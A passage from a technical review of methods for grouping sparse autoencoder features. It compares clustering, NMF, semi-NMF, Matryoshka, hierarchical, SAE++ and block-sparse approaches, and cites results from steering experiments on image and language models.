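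Topics are also much broader than the concepts on Goodfire's palette. Girrbach and Akata sorted the features from 30 million pictures into 100 topics, including "Fluffy Animals" and "Urban Environment". They regard SAE features as themes that combine to describe an input, and doubt that single features are suitable for steering. Captions can also reintroduce the sofa problem, because a caption for a cat picture may mention what the cat is sitting on.

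Researchers can use labelled data to group features without relying on words or co-activation. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) takes tokens that linguists have labelled as nouns, verbs and so on, and looks for a small group of features that predicts each label. Features for different nouns can then be in one group even if they are never active together. However, this method finds only categories that already have labels.

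### Supernodes: grouping by role

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers grouped features by hand while tracing how a language model arrives at its next word. They drew attribution graphs, which show how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output. The features came from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce the output of part of the network rather than rebuild the activation they are given. Even after they removed the less important features, a graph for one prompt could have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, so the researchers merged related features into "supernodes".

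In one graph, the model completes an acronym with "DAG", in which the D stands for "Digital". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers put them in one supernode because all three help the model produce a D, so their differences don't matter here. On another prompt, they might. A supernode for Michael Jordan likewise included features for other celebrities, and even one that was more active on the word "synergy".

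Anthropic's team tried to automate this by clustering decoder directions or the links in the graph, but neither approach produced all the groupings they needed. Their judgement, though not a measurement, fits the other evidence that no single signal identifies every useful group.

Grouping features by hand takes an experienced researcher two hours per prompt, according to an estimate cited in the post *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, and several projects have since tried to automate it. *ADAG* (2026) measures how similar two features are in what activates them and in how they affect the output. It combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5. This should keep a cat feature apart from a sofa feature, but it might also separate features for cat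 eyes and face fur, because those affect the picture differently.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives a language model written descriptions of the features and asks it to group them. In automated tests, the resulting groups are as easy to interpret as groups made by people. The paper also tests prompts that require an intermediate step, such as "The capital of the state containing Burlington is", where a model has to identify Vermont before it can answer "Montpelier". The language model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. It placed 60 per cent of transcoder features in groups, compared with 22 per cent of neurons. However, the quality of the groups is limited by the quality of the descriptions.

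### Shared features and the choice of data

Unlike most of these methods, NMF allows one feature to belong to several factors. In the example with the sofa, the cat eyes feature contributes to both the Siamese and the Persian factors, whereas K-means would have to assign it to one group. Sharing is convenient for painting, since a fur feature may be equally useful for a cat and a dog.

| Method | Basis for grouping | Data for each set of groups | Can groups share a feature? |
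|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | Co-activation | Many tokens | No |
| K-means on CLIP features | Direction, weighted by feature value | One picture | No |
| HDBSCAN | Direction | The whole dictionary | No |
| Girrbach and Akata | Associated words | A whole data set | No |
| Anthropic's supernodes | Role in the computation | One prompt | Not usually |
| Goodfire's NMF | Co-activation, weighted by feature value | The patches of one picture | Yes |

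The choice of data can matter as much as the choice of signal. In the two-picture example, the CLIP method would never group Siamese and Persian, even though their directions are similar, because it only compares features that are active in the same picture. A method that works on the whole dictionary could group them, but it would not show which combination suits a particular picture.

Goodfire's use of patches helps separate the cat from the sofa, because many patches of the sofa contain no cat. Fitting NMF to whole pictures would avoid splitting a large cat's eyes from its fur, but could also group the sofa with the cat.

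The nine cat features that Goodfire lists would be a good test case, since its SAE is public. For each pair, one could measure how often both features are active on the same patch, how often both are active in the same picture, and the cosine between their decoder directions. Features that are often active in the same picture but point in different directions are more likely to be parts, while those that point in similar directions but are rarely active in the same picture are more likely to be variants.

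## Controlled experiments: one feature against several

Researchers have steered image and language models with one SAE feature, a handful, or hundreds. They chose the features by hand, by statistical scores or by similarity, but not with NMF, so their results are only indirect evidence about how NMF factors compare with their top features.

### Complementary, redundant and irrelevant features

Imagine that pushing an activation along some direction $t$ would produce a perfect cat's head. Two features have cosines $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $t$, and a cosine of $c$ with each other. If we blend them with equal weights, the cosine between the blend and $t$ is:

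$$\frac{a_1 + a_2}{\sqrt{2 + 2c}}$$

Suppose that the first feature has a cosine of 0.6 with $t$. The effect of adding a second feature depends on what it contributes:

| Second feature | Its cosine with $t$ | Its cosine with the first feature | Blend's cosine with $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.60 |
| Complementary | 0.6 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Redundant | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

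The cosine ignores length, so these figures compare the directions at equal length. Adding the second feature helps only if the ratio $a_2/a_1$ is above $\sqrt{2+2c} - 1$. This threshold is 0.41 for features at right angles and 0.95 for the near-duplicate in the table, so a near-duplicate has to be almost as good as the original to be worth adding.

Better weights would prevent the harm, because an irrelevant feature can have a weight of zero. But someone has to find those weights, and NMF doesn't test what the features do. As before, the cosine is only a rough guide to the effect on the picture.

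### What a single feature can draw

Surkov and colleagues tested single features of down.2.1, the block that Paint With Ember uses, with their own SAE of 5,120 features. They gave SDXL-Turbo an empty prompt and replaced everything that the block would normally add to each patch with one decoder direction:

$$x_{\text{out}} = x_{\text{in}} + \gamma\, k\, \mu_i\, d_i$$

Here $x_{\text{in}}$ and $x_{\text{out}}$ are the activations before and after the block, and $\mu_i$ is the average value of the feature when it is active. The strength $\gamma$ is normally 1. Multiplying by $k$ makes up for the other features, which are all off.

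With $k = 10$, the feature gets ten times its usual value, which is a strong push. Ten features with equal values and directions at right angles would together push only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as far as one of them. If a feature produces nothing recognisable in this test, a weak push is unlikely to be the reason.

The language model GPT-4o labelled each feature after looking at pictures that activated it, but not at the pictures that the feature produced by itself. Surkov and colleagues then used CLIP to measure how well various pictures matched the labels:

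| Pictures | Average similarity to the label |
|---|---|
| Random pictures | 0.12 |
| Pictures made with the feature alone | 0.19 |
| Pictures that strongly activate the feature | 0.21 |
| Pictures generated from the label itself | 0.25 |

So on average, a single feature produces much of what it detects. This is good evidence that one feature can be enough for some concepts, but it doesn't show whether one is enough for a cat's head, because a feature that detects cat eyes would score well in this test just by producing cat eyes.

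A feature can produce its concept well and still be inactive in many pictures of it. For each label, the researchers generated pictures from the 100 most similar prompts in a large collection. The feature was active in at least part of the picture in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for random prompts. They suggest that it was inactive in the others because some labels were wrong and SDXL-Turbo sometimes ignored the prompt. Feature splitting could also contribute, if another feature represented the concept in those pictures.

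In one example, several features contributed to the same part of the image. The prompt was for a professor sloth in a tuxedo at a barbecue party. Turning off one feature changed the type of suit, and turning off another changed the shirt, so these two look complementary. Turning off either of two party features removed some strings of lights. One of these features also responds to party decorations in general and the other to various celebration backgrounds, so they seem to overlap.

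### Moving groups of features between pictures

In their editing benchmark, RIEBench, Surkov and colleagues varied the number of features they moved from one picture to another. To turn a bunny into a pig, for example, they scored each feature by its share of the total feature values in the pig minus its share in the bunny. A feature with 10 per cent of the total in the pig and 2 per cent in the bunny would score 0.08. They added the features with the highest scores and, for most types of edit, subtracted those with the lowest. An NMF factor can only add features, so it corresponds to the adding half of this procedure.

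The benchmark has 296 pairs of pictures and nine types of edit. The researchers compared SAE features with neurons and with a simpler method that moves the whole activation. For the same amount of change to the picture, SAE features matched the intended edit better for every type except deleting an object. A deleted object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

Moving more features at a strength of 1 brought the result closer to that of moving the whole activation, apart from the SAE's reconstruction error. Moving the whole activation usually worked less well for a given amount of change, so the benefit of moving selected features must come partly from leaving out the rest. In one example, an edit to turn a photograph of a clown into pixel art, the researchers concluded that they should have moved fewer features, probably at a lower strength.

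We can't infer from the benchmark how many features a cat's head needs in Goodfire's tool. Surkov and colleagues ranked the features of four blocks together, so a group could contain features from all four, and few of those features came from down.2.1. Their SAEs for this test also allowed 160 active features per patch, compared with an average of ten in Goodfire's.

A blend also can't recover what the SAE's reconstruction has lost. Their SAE for down.2.1, with a dictionary of 5,120 features and ten active per patch, explained 74 per cent of the variance. Goodfire's dictionary is twice as large, so its reconstruction should lose somewhat less.

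### Keeping only a few features

In *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported results for one, five, ten and 50 features, but measured recognition, not steering. They replaced activations inside CLIP with an SAE's reconstruction, using only the features most often active for each class of picture. CLIP then classified each picture by comparing it with written descriptions.

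The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Food101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of food. The dictionaries have 49,152 features. Sparsemax is the paper's own SAE, which calculates a separate threshold for each input instead of using a fixed $k$.

| SAE | 1 feature | 5 | 10 | 50 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, $k = 24$ | 1.0 | 24.4 | 42.9 | 66.8 | 47.7 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 24$ | 7.4 | 44.5 | 49.5 | 69.4 | 75.6 |
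| Sparsemax | 26.1 | 51.7 | 59.2 | 69.5 | 80.0 |

The single feature from the top-k SAE did no better than guessing, which would be right about 1 per cent of the time. Five features did far better than one in every SAE, including BatchTopK, the type that Goodfire uses. However, the top-k SAE's accuracy fell by 19 points when it used all its features instead of 50.

The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from the poor results for one feature. The features most often active on pictures of pizza may also be active on most other food, so choosing by frequency can miss the feature that best distinguishes pizza. A reconstruction from one feature also lacks nearly everything else that CLIP's later layers normally receive. Steering usually adds a feature to an otherwise intact activation, which is a much easier test for a single feature.

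Wang and colleagues also chose the features separately for each class. If they used a picture's true class to decide which features to keep, as their description suggests, the selection gave CLIP information about the correct class. The figures are therefore better for comparing SAEs than for estimating how many features a concept needs.

### How hard to push

A useful feature can seem to have no effect if a researcher applies it in the wrong way. The standard SDXL model makes two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and amplifies the difference between them. When Surkov and colleagues added a tiger-texture feature to both predictions, the texture didn't appear. It did appear when they added the feature at half the strength to only the prediction with the prompt.

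In down.2.1, strengthening a feature considerably changed the picture's colours both inside and outside the area where the feature was active. A researcher who doubles the strength of a top feature to make up for the missing part of a blend may therefore spoil the background.

An experiment with the language model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct shows how narrow the useful range of feature strengths can be. The researchers wanted the model to bring the Eiffel Tower into its answers, as Anthropic's altered model had done with the Golden Gate Bridge. They found one clear Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15, near the middle of the network, and tried it at many strengths.

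Weak pushes had no visible effect, and strong ones produced repetitive nonsense. The best strength was roughly half the length of a typical activation in that layer, or about twice the highest value the feature had reached naturally. The best strength also varied between prompts. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, but its ideas for starting a business didn't clearly mention the tower. At 11, the business answer mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" became gibberish.

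The researchers scored answers as in AxBench, the benchmark in which Wu and colleagues (2025) found prompting more effective than SAE features. A language model gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. This prevents a fluent answer that never mentions the tower, or incoherent text about it, from scoring well.

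| Method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 1.03 | 1.35 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Asking in the prompt | – | – | 1.55 | 1.67 |

The overall score of 0.44 is much lower than you would expect from the three averages, because the researchers calculated it for each answer before averaging. The lowest possible overall score above zero is 1, so at least 56 per cent of the answers must have scored zero on at least one of the three measures. This means that even the single strength that was best on average failed on most prompts.

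In AxBench, SAE steering scored about 0.2 and prompting about 0.9. The two experiments used different models, concepts and judges, so the higher score for the Eiffel Tower doesn't show that the method had improved. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, the researchers improved their results by setting the feature to a fixed value instead of adding to its value, and by discouraging the model from repeating words. Wu and colleagues, however, had found that adding worked better in Google's Gemma models.

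### Eight features for one landmark

The same researchers expected several Eiffel Tower features to work better than one. They searched the available SAEs, found 19 candidates in seven layers and kept the eight from layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Each feature needed its own strength. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next strengths to try using a statistical model of the scores so far.

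They first optimised two features and then all eight. In both cases, fluency and instruction following improved, but the answers mentioned the tower a little less. The overall score was only slightly higher than with one feature.

The researchers offer two explanations. The features may have been redundant, since those in layers 15 and 19 responded to many of the same texts. Or the search may have missed the best strengths, because the scores varied a lot between prompts and even between answers to the same prompt.

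Their choice of features also made redundancy likely. They kept only features that clearly referred to the Eiffel Tower and discarded those for Paris, towers or famous landmarks in general. This is a sensible way to find the best single feature, but it removes the features most likely to complement that one. The cat's head blend, by contrast, combines different parts.

The features were also in different layers, whereas an NMF factor blends features from one layer. A push in layer 15 affects later layers and may already activate the Eiffel Tower feature in layer 19, in which case pushing that feature as well would mostly repeat the first push's effect. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that duplicates add little, but weak evidence about blends like Goodfire's.

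### Which features to add

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared larger groups of features from the same SAE. They steered Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B in three tasks: handling conflicting knowledge, changing a text's sentiment and reducing toxicity. The usual approach gives every feature a statistical score, such as the difference in its average value between toxic and harmless text. It then blends the highest-scoring features, weighted by their average values.

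As the number of features increased from 100 to 1,500, success generally rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. The researchers also tested 32 groups that each combined the top 50 features with another 50 drawn at random from those ranked 50th to 150th. Some of these groups did better than the top 100 features, so the highest-scoring features were not always the best group. However, with 32 random groups, one could easily do well by chance.

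Their own method starts from high-scoring "core" features and adds those with the most similar decoder directions. It multiplies the weight of each added feature by its cosine with the closest core feature, so less similar features count for less. They compared this with simpler choices for reducing toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. These are averages over four ways of scoring the features:

| Features in the blend | Success rate (%) |
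|---|---|
| Core features only | 65.7 |
| Core features and random others | 66.4 |
| Ten times as many high-scoring features | 66.5 |
| Usual number of high-scoring features | 68.6 |
| Core features and similar ones | 69.9 |

Adding suitable features to the core raised success by about four points, while adding random ones hardly helped. This is the best evidence so far that adding well-chosen features can improve a blend. However, the advantage over the usual selection was small, averaging 1.4 points across the main tests on the two models and ranging from almost nothing to 4.5. On the larger model, Gemma-3-12B, results improved in 11 of 12 comparisons.

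Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to feature splitting. They suggest that the similar features are fragments of one concept, and that combining them restores its full effect. Their examples support this only partly. A feature for anger had two neighbours for strong negative emotions, with cosines of about 0.2. But a feature for differing perspectives in relationships had a neighbour for programming errors, and one for medical test results had a neighbour for punctuation marks, both with cosines of 0.44.

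They calculated that a cosine above 0.24 is very unlikely to occur by chance, but most of the sensible neighbours in these examples were below 0.24 and the strangest ones were well above it. An automated system wrote the feature descriptions, which may be wrong. If they are right, this is another case of similar directions with different meanings.

Even the sensible neighbours were far from duplicates. A cosine of 0.2 is an angle of 78 degrees, so adding such a feature substantially changes the direction of the push unless its weight is small. This fits the earlier calculation, in which useful features help most when they are not aligned with each other.

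The steering formula adds up the selected features without normalising the sum, so using ten times as many features can lengthen the steering vector as well as change its direction. Either change could have caused the fall in success. Separating the two effects would require steering vectors of equal length, as in the test proposed for the cat's head. The smallest group in the sweep had 100 features, so the sweep doesn't show how one feature compares with five.

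Using selected features did at least work better than using the entire activation in most of these tests. When Liu and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B away from toxic text with the full difference between the two sets of activations, they succeeded 67.9 per cent of the time. They succeeded 80.8 per cent of the time with the features that had the largest differences in average value, and 85.3 per cent when they added similar features. The image edits also showed that a group of features can work better than everything at once.

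### Steering towards a whole category

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering can make a language model mention a wide range of examples of a broad concept. Its benchmark covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. It adds a diversity score to the three scores from AxBench, so a method that makes the model mention only lions will score poorly.

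For SAEs, they chose 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 features whose activity best predicted the concept. They then mixed the features at random many times and steered with each mixture:

$$s = q_1 d_1 + q_2 d_2 + \dots + q_k d_k$$

They drew each weight $q_i$ from a normal distribution centred on zero, so it was as likely to be negative as positive. With eight features, only one mixture in 256 has no negative weights. Most mixtures therefore subtract some animal features while adding others, which an NMF factor never does.

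On the small model Gemma-3-1B, SAE features scored 0.99 out of 2 on average, using the best number of features for each concept. A single direction, the difference between average activations with and without the concept, scored 1.04. This comparison is weak evidence about non-negative blends, because the random signs may have cancelled much of what the features had in common.

The best methods started from the average activation for the concept and varied it in a few directions, scoring up to 1.59. They did consistently worse when they started from zero. On Gemma-3-1B, even adding random noise to the average scored 1.39, but this worked much less well on the other models.

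The average activation is closely related to a blend of features. Because an SAE's decoder only adds up weighted directions, the average of its reconstructions is:

$$\bar{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \bar{z}_1 d_1 + \bar{z}_2 d_2 + \dots + \bar{z}_m d_m$$

The weights $\bar{z}_i$ are the average feature values, which are never negative. So, up to the reconstruction error, the most useful part of these methods is the decoder offset plus a blend with non-negative weights. This fits the earlier example of the three breeds, where adding their features strengthened what all cats have in common.

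The average differs from a typical NMF factor in two ways. It includes every feature that tends to be active in sentences about animals, even those for grammar or style. It also comes from labelled examples, so, unlike NMF, it can combine variants that are never active together.

A fixed blend may also be too narrow for a whole category. When Appapogu and colleagues added single directions to the activation, the model often repeated the same few members of the category, so they instead moved the activation part of the way towards each sampled point. Repetition is not a problem when painting one cat's head, but to paint "an animal", the weights would probably have to vary from one picture to the next.

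The same method could test blends more directly by comparing the concept's average feature values, an NMF factor and the best single feature, all scaled to the same length, and then letting the non-negative weights vary around each blend. Comparing results for parts of a cat's head and kinds of animal would show whether the best way to combine features depends on the concept.

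## Comparison with methods that learn groups directly

NMF can only combine features that an SAE has already learned, so its factors inherit any flaws in the SAE's dictionary. To avoid this, researchers can either skip the SAE and factorise the network's neurons, or train an SAE that forms groups as it learns.

### Factorising the neurons

Olah and colleagues applied NMF to the neurons of GoogLeNet, where none of the values were negative. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, extended the idea to language models, whose neurons can take negative values. They worked mainly with GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and factorised the neurons in the MLP layers, which process each token separately. An MLP layer calculates a value $a_j$ for each neuron, multiplies the neuron's output vector $v_j$ by $a_j$, and adds up the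 results.

Their method is semi-NMF:

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

Here $A$ has one row per neuron and one column per token. Each column of $Z$ is a factor, a list of neuron weights that can be negative. $Y$ holds the factor strengths, which can't be negative. The algorithm alternates between calculating the best $Z$ directly for a fixed $Y$ and improving $Y$ with a multiplicative update while $Z$ stays fixed.

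This alone would give almost every neuron some weight in every factor. Shafran and colleagues therefore keep a fixed percentage of each factor's weights, choosing the largest regardless of sign, and set the rest to zero. If they kept half, for example, (5, −3, 0.4, −0.2) would become (5, −3, 0, 0). The factor's direction is then:

$$f_i = \sum_j z_{ij}\, v_j$$

This is the same formula as for a blend of SAE features, with the neurons' output vectors in place of the decoder directions. The blend is also fixed, but it can subtract vectors as well as add them, and the vectors are part of the network itself.

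To test whether a factor detects a concept, Shafran and colleagues asked a language model to describe the texts in which the factor was strongest. They generated five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones, and checked which set matched the factor better. More than 75 per cent of the factors matched the set that fitted the description. The scores with 100 factors per layer were similar to or better than those of large published SAEs, and better than those of SAEs with the same training data and number of features.

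For steering, they started each text with "I think that" and pushed the activations along a factor's direction. They set the strength of each push by how much it changed the model's output probabilities, and tried the same seven amounts of change for every method. This removes much of the problem of unequal pushes. The factors beat both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means, which uses labelled text and subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average with it.

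However, the test used only 100 random features from the published SAEs, and checked whether steering with each one produced what its own description said. It therefore compares a typical factor with a typical feature, and the two may represent different kinds of concept. A broad factor could be easier to steer with than a narrow feature. Shafran and colleagues also steered with only one SAE feature at a time, and a combination of SAE features might have worked as well as a combination of neurons.

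Their work on weekdays shows more clearly what a blend contains. They found a factor for each day in GPT-2 Large, then separated the neurons that all seven factors share from those exclusive to one day. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the model's scores for all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's exclusive neurons raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. This closely resembles the earlier example of three cat breeds, which share one direction and also have one each of their own.

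Semi-NMF can also find the shared concept. In GPT-2 Small, Shafran and colleagues applied it again to the factors, using each factor's neuron weights as a new column of data. Factors for single days merged into factors for the middle and end of the week, and then into one for "day of week", because the days share neurons. NMF on SAE features would struggle to do this, since features for different days are rarely active together.

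In a survey co-written with Shafran and Geva, Barez and colleagues call semi-NMF competitive with SAEs in small-scale evaluations, but caution that large-scale systematic comparisons are still limited. Shafran and colleagues tested fewer than 500 factors at a time, while published SAEs have tens of thousands of features. Scaling semi-NMF up takes a lot of compute.

### General features alongside specific ones

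A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. The first $m_1$ features form the smallest dictionary, the first $m_2$ form the next, and so on. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from later features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \big\lVert x - \hat{x}_{(i)} \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{(i)}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m_i$ features alone. The SAE also needs a sparsity rule, as before.

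This loss discourages feature absorption. In the earlier example, an ordinary cat had the activation $g$ and a Siamese had $g + s_1$. Suppose that the smallest dictionary contains only the general cat feature, with direction $g$, and the full dictionary adds one more feature. For a Siamese, the two options are:

| | Error of the small dictionary | Error of the full dictionary | Sum of feature values |
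|---|---|---|---|
| The cat feature is active, with a feature for what is special about a Siamese | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A "Siamese cat" feature replaces the cat feature | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |

The standard loss is lower for the second option, but the Matryoshka loss adds an extra error of 1 when the cat feature is left inactive. With an ordinary sparsity penalty, absorption would then reduce the total loss only if $\lambda$ were above about 1.7.

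*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares SAEs on artificial data in which every specific feature appears with a more general one. A standard SAE with the right number of features turned the general feature off when a specific one was active, but the Matryoshka SAE did not. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Matryoshka SAEs also showed much less absorption and splitting than other SAEs in tests on Gemma-2-2B, with competitive reconstruction, though some of these problems remain.

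A Matryoshka SAE could therefore make a blend unnecessary by providing a general cat feature. It might learn a feature for an average cat's head, if the smallest dictionary had no room for separate eyes, fur and ears. But the nesting doesn't specify which narrow features belong to which general one, so users would still have to work out the groups.

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build those links into the SAE. Each general feature has its own small SAE for more specific features, which runs only when the general feature is active:

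$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in K} \big( z_j d_j + U_j\, \text{SAE}_j(P_j x) \big)$$

$K$ is the set of active general features. $P_j$ reduces the activation to a few dimensions, the small SAE selects one specific feature there, and $U_j$ maps the result back to the original space. For example, a corgi is represented as the "dog" direction plus a correction specific to corgis. The loss includes the error of the full reconstruction and 0.1 times the error from the general features alone. Two smaller terms discourage overlap between features and encourage sparsity.

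The extra level requires very little computation. With about 16,000 general features, 32 of them active, and four dimensions for each small SAE, the conversions add about 1.6 per cent to the computation for the top level. The SAE then has over a quarter of a million specific features. Muchane and colleagues trained their models on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B, and one version matched the reconstruction of a standard SAE that needed four times as much computation.

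They also found less absorption and less duplication. When they translated English sentences into French and compared the eight strongest features on the last token, an average of 8.4 features out of a possible 16 appeared in only one language, compared with 9.8 for a standard SAE. Five other language pairs showed similar improvements. Reconstruction was still far from perfect, and some features remained hard to interpret.

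This design suits cat breeds better than the parts of a cat's head. A user could keep "cat" and replace "Siamese" with "Persian", which a fixed NMF blend doesn't allow. But only one specific feature can be active under each general one, so eyes, fur and ears could not all be active under "cat's head" on the same patch.

### Training a second SAE on the first one's features

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, train two SAEs together. The first reconstructs activations as usual. The second treats the first one's decoder directions as its data, and reconstructs each from a few higher-level directions. For example, features for trucks and jeeps can share a higher-level direction for vehicles. The combined loss is:

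$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1 + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big( \lVert d_j - \hat{d}_j \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2 S_j \Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_1$ is the ordinary SAE loss, $n$ is the number of features in the first SAE, $\hat{d}_j$ is the second SAE's reconstruction of decoder direction $d_j$, and $S_j$ is its sparsity penalty. Because the second part of the loss also depends on $d_j$, training can change the features to make them easier to group, whereas NMF is applied to a finished dictionary and can't change its features.

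Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three models that take both images and text. They scored each group by the similarity of the pictures that activated its features, with a maximum score of 1. SAE++ had the highest average in all 12 combinations of model and data set, with averages from 0.74 to 0.99. Matryoshka SAEs, usually the next best, scored from 0.46 to 0.99.

They also compared learning the groups with adding them afterwards, using photographs from ImageNet and the model Qwen3-VL:

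| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both SAEs trained together | 0.78 |
| Hierarchical clustering of the first SAE's features | 0.70 |
| Spectral clustering of the first SAE's features | 0.65 |
| Two SAEs, with no gradients passing between them | 0.63 |

Without joint training, the second SAE did worse than ordinary clustering, so the advantage seems to come from letting the groups shape the features. This is good evidence for learning groups during training, but both clustering methods used decoder directions. The one alternative based on co-activation, a stacked SAE in which the second SAE compresses the first one's feature values, scored only 0.33. Zhao and colleagues did not test NMF.

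Their steering test is one of the closest to the cat-head comparison. They chose ten groups at random and tried to insert each group's concept into the model's descriptions of 100 photographs, and then to suppress it. Four language models judged the results, with these average success rates:

| Features steered | Insertion (%) | Suppression (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Random concepts | 11.1 | 12.4 |
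| Matched Matryoshka group | 40.9 | 23.6 |
| Best single feature from the SAE++ group | 59.9 | 34.1 |
| Whole SAE++ group | 71.0 | 40.1 |

All four judges preferred the whole group to its best feature, by 9 to 13 points for insertion and 4 to 9 for suppression. So a group can beat even a carefully chosen feature, although ten concepts is a small sample.

The mixture may not explain the whole advantage, because the group may also push harder than the single feature. In the same model and on the same photographs, the median group had a similarity score of 1.00, so in at least half of the groups the features responded to nearly the same pictures. Adding near-duplicate features changes the direction of a push only slightly but makes it much larger. Zhao and colleagues set the strength using the group's average activation on ten pictures, which does not ensure that the group and the single feature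 push equally hard.

### Blocks instead of single directions

The previous methods still build everything from single directions. Goodfire's block-sparse featurizers, described in *Structuring Sparsity*, use small groups of directions called blocks (unrelated to the parts of a network that also go by that name). Each block has $b$ directions and therefore $b$ values. The ideal objective penalises the number of active blocks:

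$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_g z_g D_g \Big\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active blocks})$$

$D_g$ contains the directions of block $g$, and $z_g$ contains its values, which can be negative. The length of $z_g$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction determines which version is present. In a two-dimensional block, (3, 4) and (−4, 3) both have length 5 but represent different versions of the concept. An NMF factor is effectively a one-dimensional block in which only the strength can change.

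Minimising this objective exactly is too slow, so Fel and colleagues tried three approximations. The simplest keeps the $k$ blocks with the greatest length. The second does the same but makes the directions in each block orthonormal and uses them for both encoding and decoding. The third replaces the count with the sum of the blocks' lengths.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun first tested all three on artificial data made by adding up points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. A single block explained 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in its matching shape's contribution, compared with about 53 per cent for a standard SAE. The SAE could use its best directions for each shape, as many as the block had, so choosing a group of features afterwards didn't close the gap. However, the data followed the same assumptions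 as the new method, which gave that method an advantage.

For the vision model DINOv3, where the true structure is unknown, Fel and colleagues measured how many bits it takes to describe an activation. Blocks save bits because one label identifies several directions. Suppose 40 of 4,000 directions are active. Identifying them individually takes about 319 bits, but if they form ten complete blocks of four, identifying those blocks among 1,000 takes about 78. The saving is worthwhile only if the directions in a block are useful together. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Even when blocks could use up to 16 dimensions, they used about three on average.

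An NMF factor painted at one strength gives every patch the same mixture of features, but a cat's head needs eyes in some patches and a nose in another. Blocks could, in principle, let a user paint these separately, because the values within a block can differ between patches. In a picture of a rabbit, for example, one block covered the whole face but had different values at the nose and eyes.

Fel and colleagues' steering experiments varied objects that the prompt already named. They asked SDXL for a pretzel and fixed the pretzel block at different points during the four steps of generation, which produced pretzels with different twists and knots. For other concepts, they fitted a grid to the values that the block takes in real images, so that the steered values stayed close to natural activations. Moving across one grid changed a hat's brim, crown and orientation. These results show that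 a block can vary a concept, but not that it can create one from an empty prompt. Fel and colleagues also give only examples, without success rates.

### When grouping didn't help

*Negative Results on Group SAEs* describes several months of unsuccessful work on a similar idea. The researchers divided an SAE's features into fixed groups and changed the sparsity penalty to the sum of the groups' lengths:

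$$\lambda \sum_g \lVert z_g \rVert_2$$

Two active features with values 3 and 4 add 7 to the penalty if they are in separate groups, but only 5 if they are in the same group. Minimising the penalty therefore pushes the SAE to put features that are active together in the same group.

They first tried groups of two on an artificial data set with 1,600 circles. Each group learned two copies of the same direction. The penalty encourages this because splitting a value of 1 equally between two copies gives the same reconstruction but lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.71. Adding a term that discouraged similar directions stopped the duplication, but the SAE still used several groups for each circle. One group could not have been enough, because two non-negative features can't cover a whole circle.

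On GPT-2, the new SAE reconstructed activations slightly better than a basic SAE at the same sparsity, and many groups contained related features. But the groups showed little interesting structure, and clustering an ordinary SAE might have found the same ones. Both kinds of SAE needed many features for the days of the week and the months. Fixed groups were also a problem when features started in the wrong ones. When the researchers shuffled the features between groups in a test on artificial data, further training didn't return them to the right groups.

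One of Fel and colleagues' three versions uses the same penalty and does recover the artificial shapes. An important difference is that their values can be negative. When they allowed negative values in another recent method and made it select whole blocks, the variance it explained rose from 71 to 85 per cent. The kind of model may also matter, since they used vision models and suspect that blocks suit language poorly. The negative results are therefore a reason for caution about fixed groups of non-negative features in language models, but weaker evidence against blocks in image models.

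### What NMF on a finished SAE still offers

| Method | Training | Reuse across inputs | Variation within a concept | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF on SAE features | Quick fit for each image, once an SAE exists | Features, but usually not factors | Strength only, unless several factors are combined | Change the strength in each patch or the weight of each feature |
| Semi-NMF on neurons | One fit per data set, with no SAE | Yes | Strength only, unless several factors are combined | Change the strength; single neurons are harder to label |
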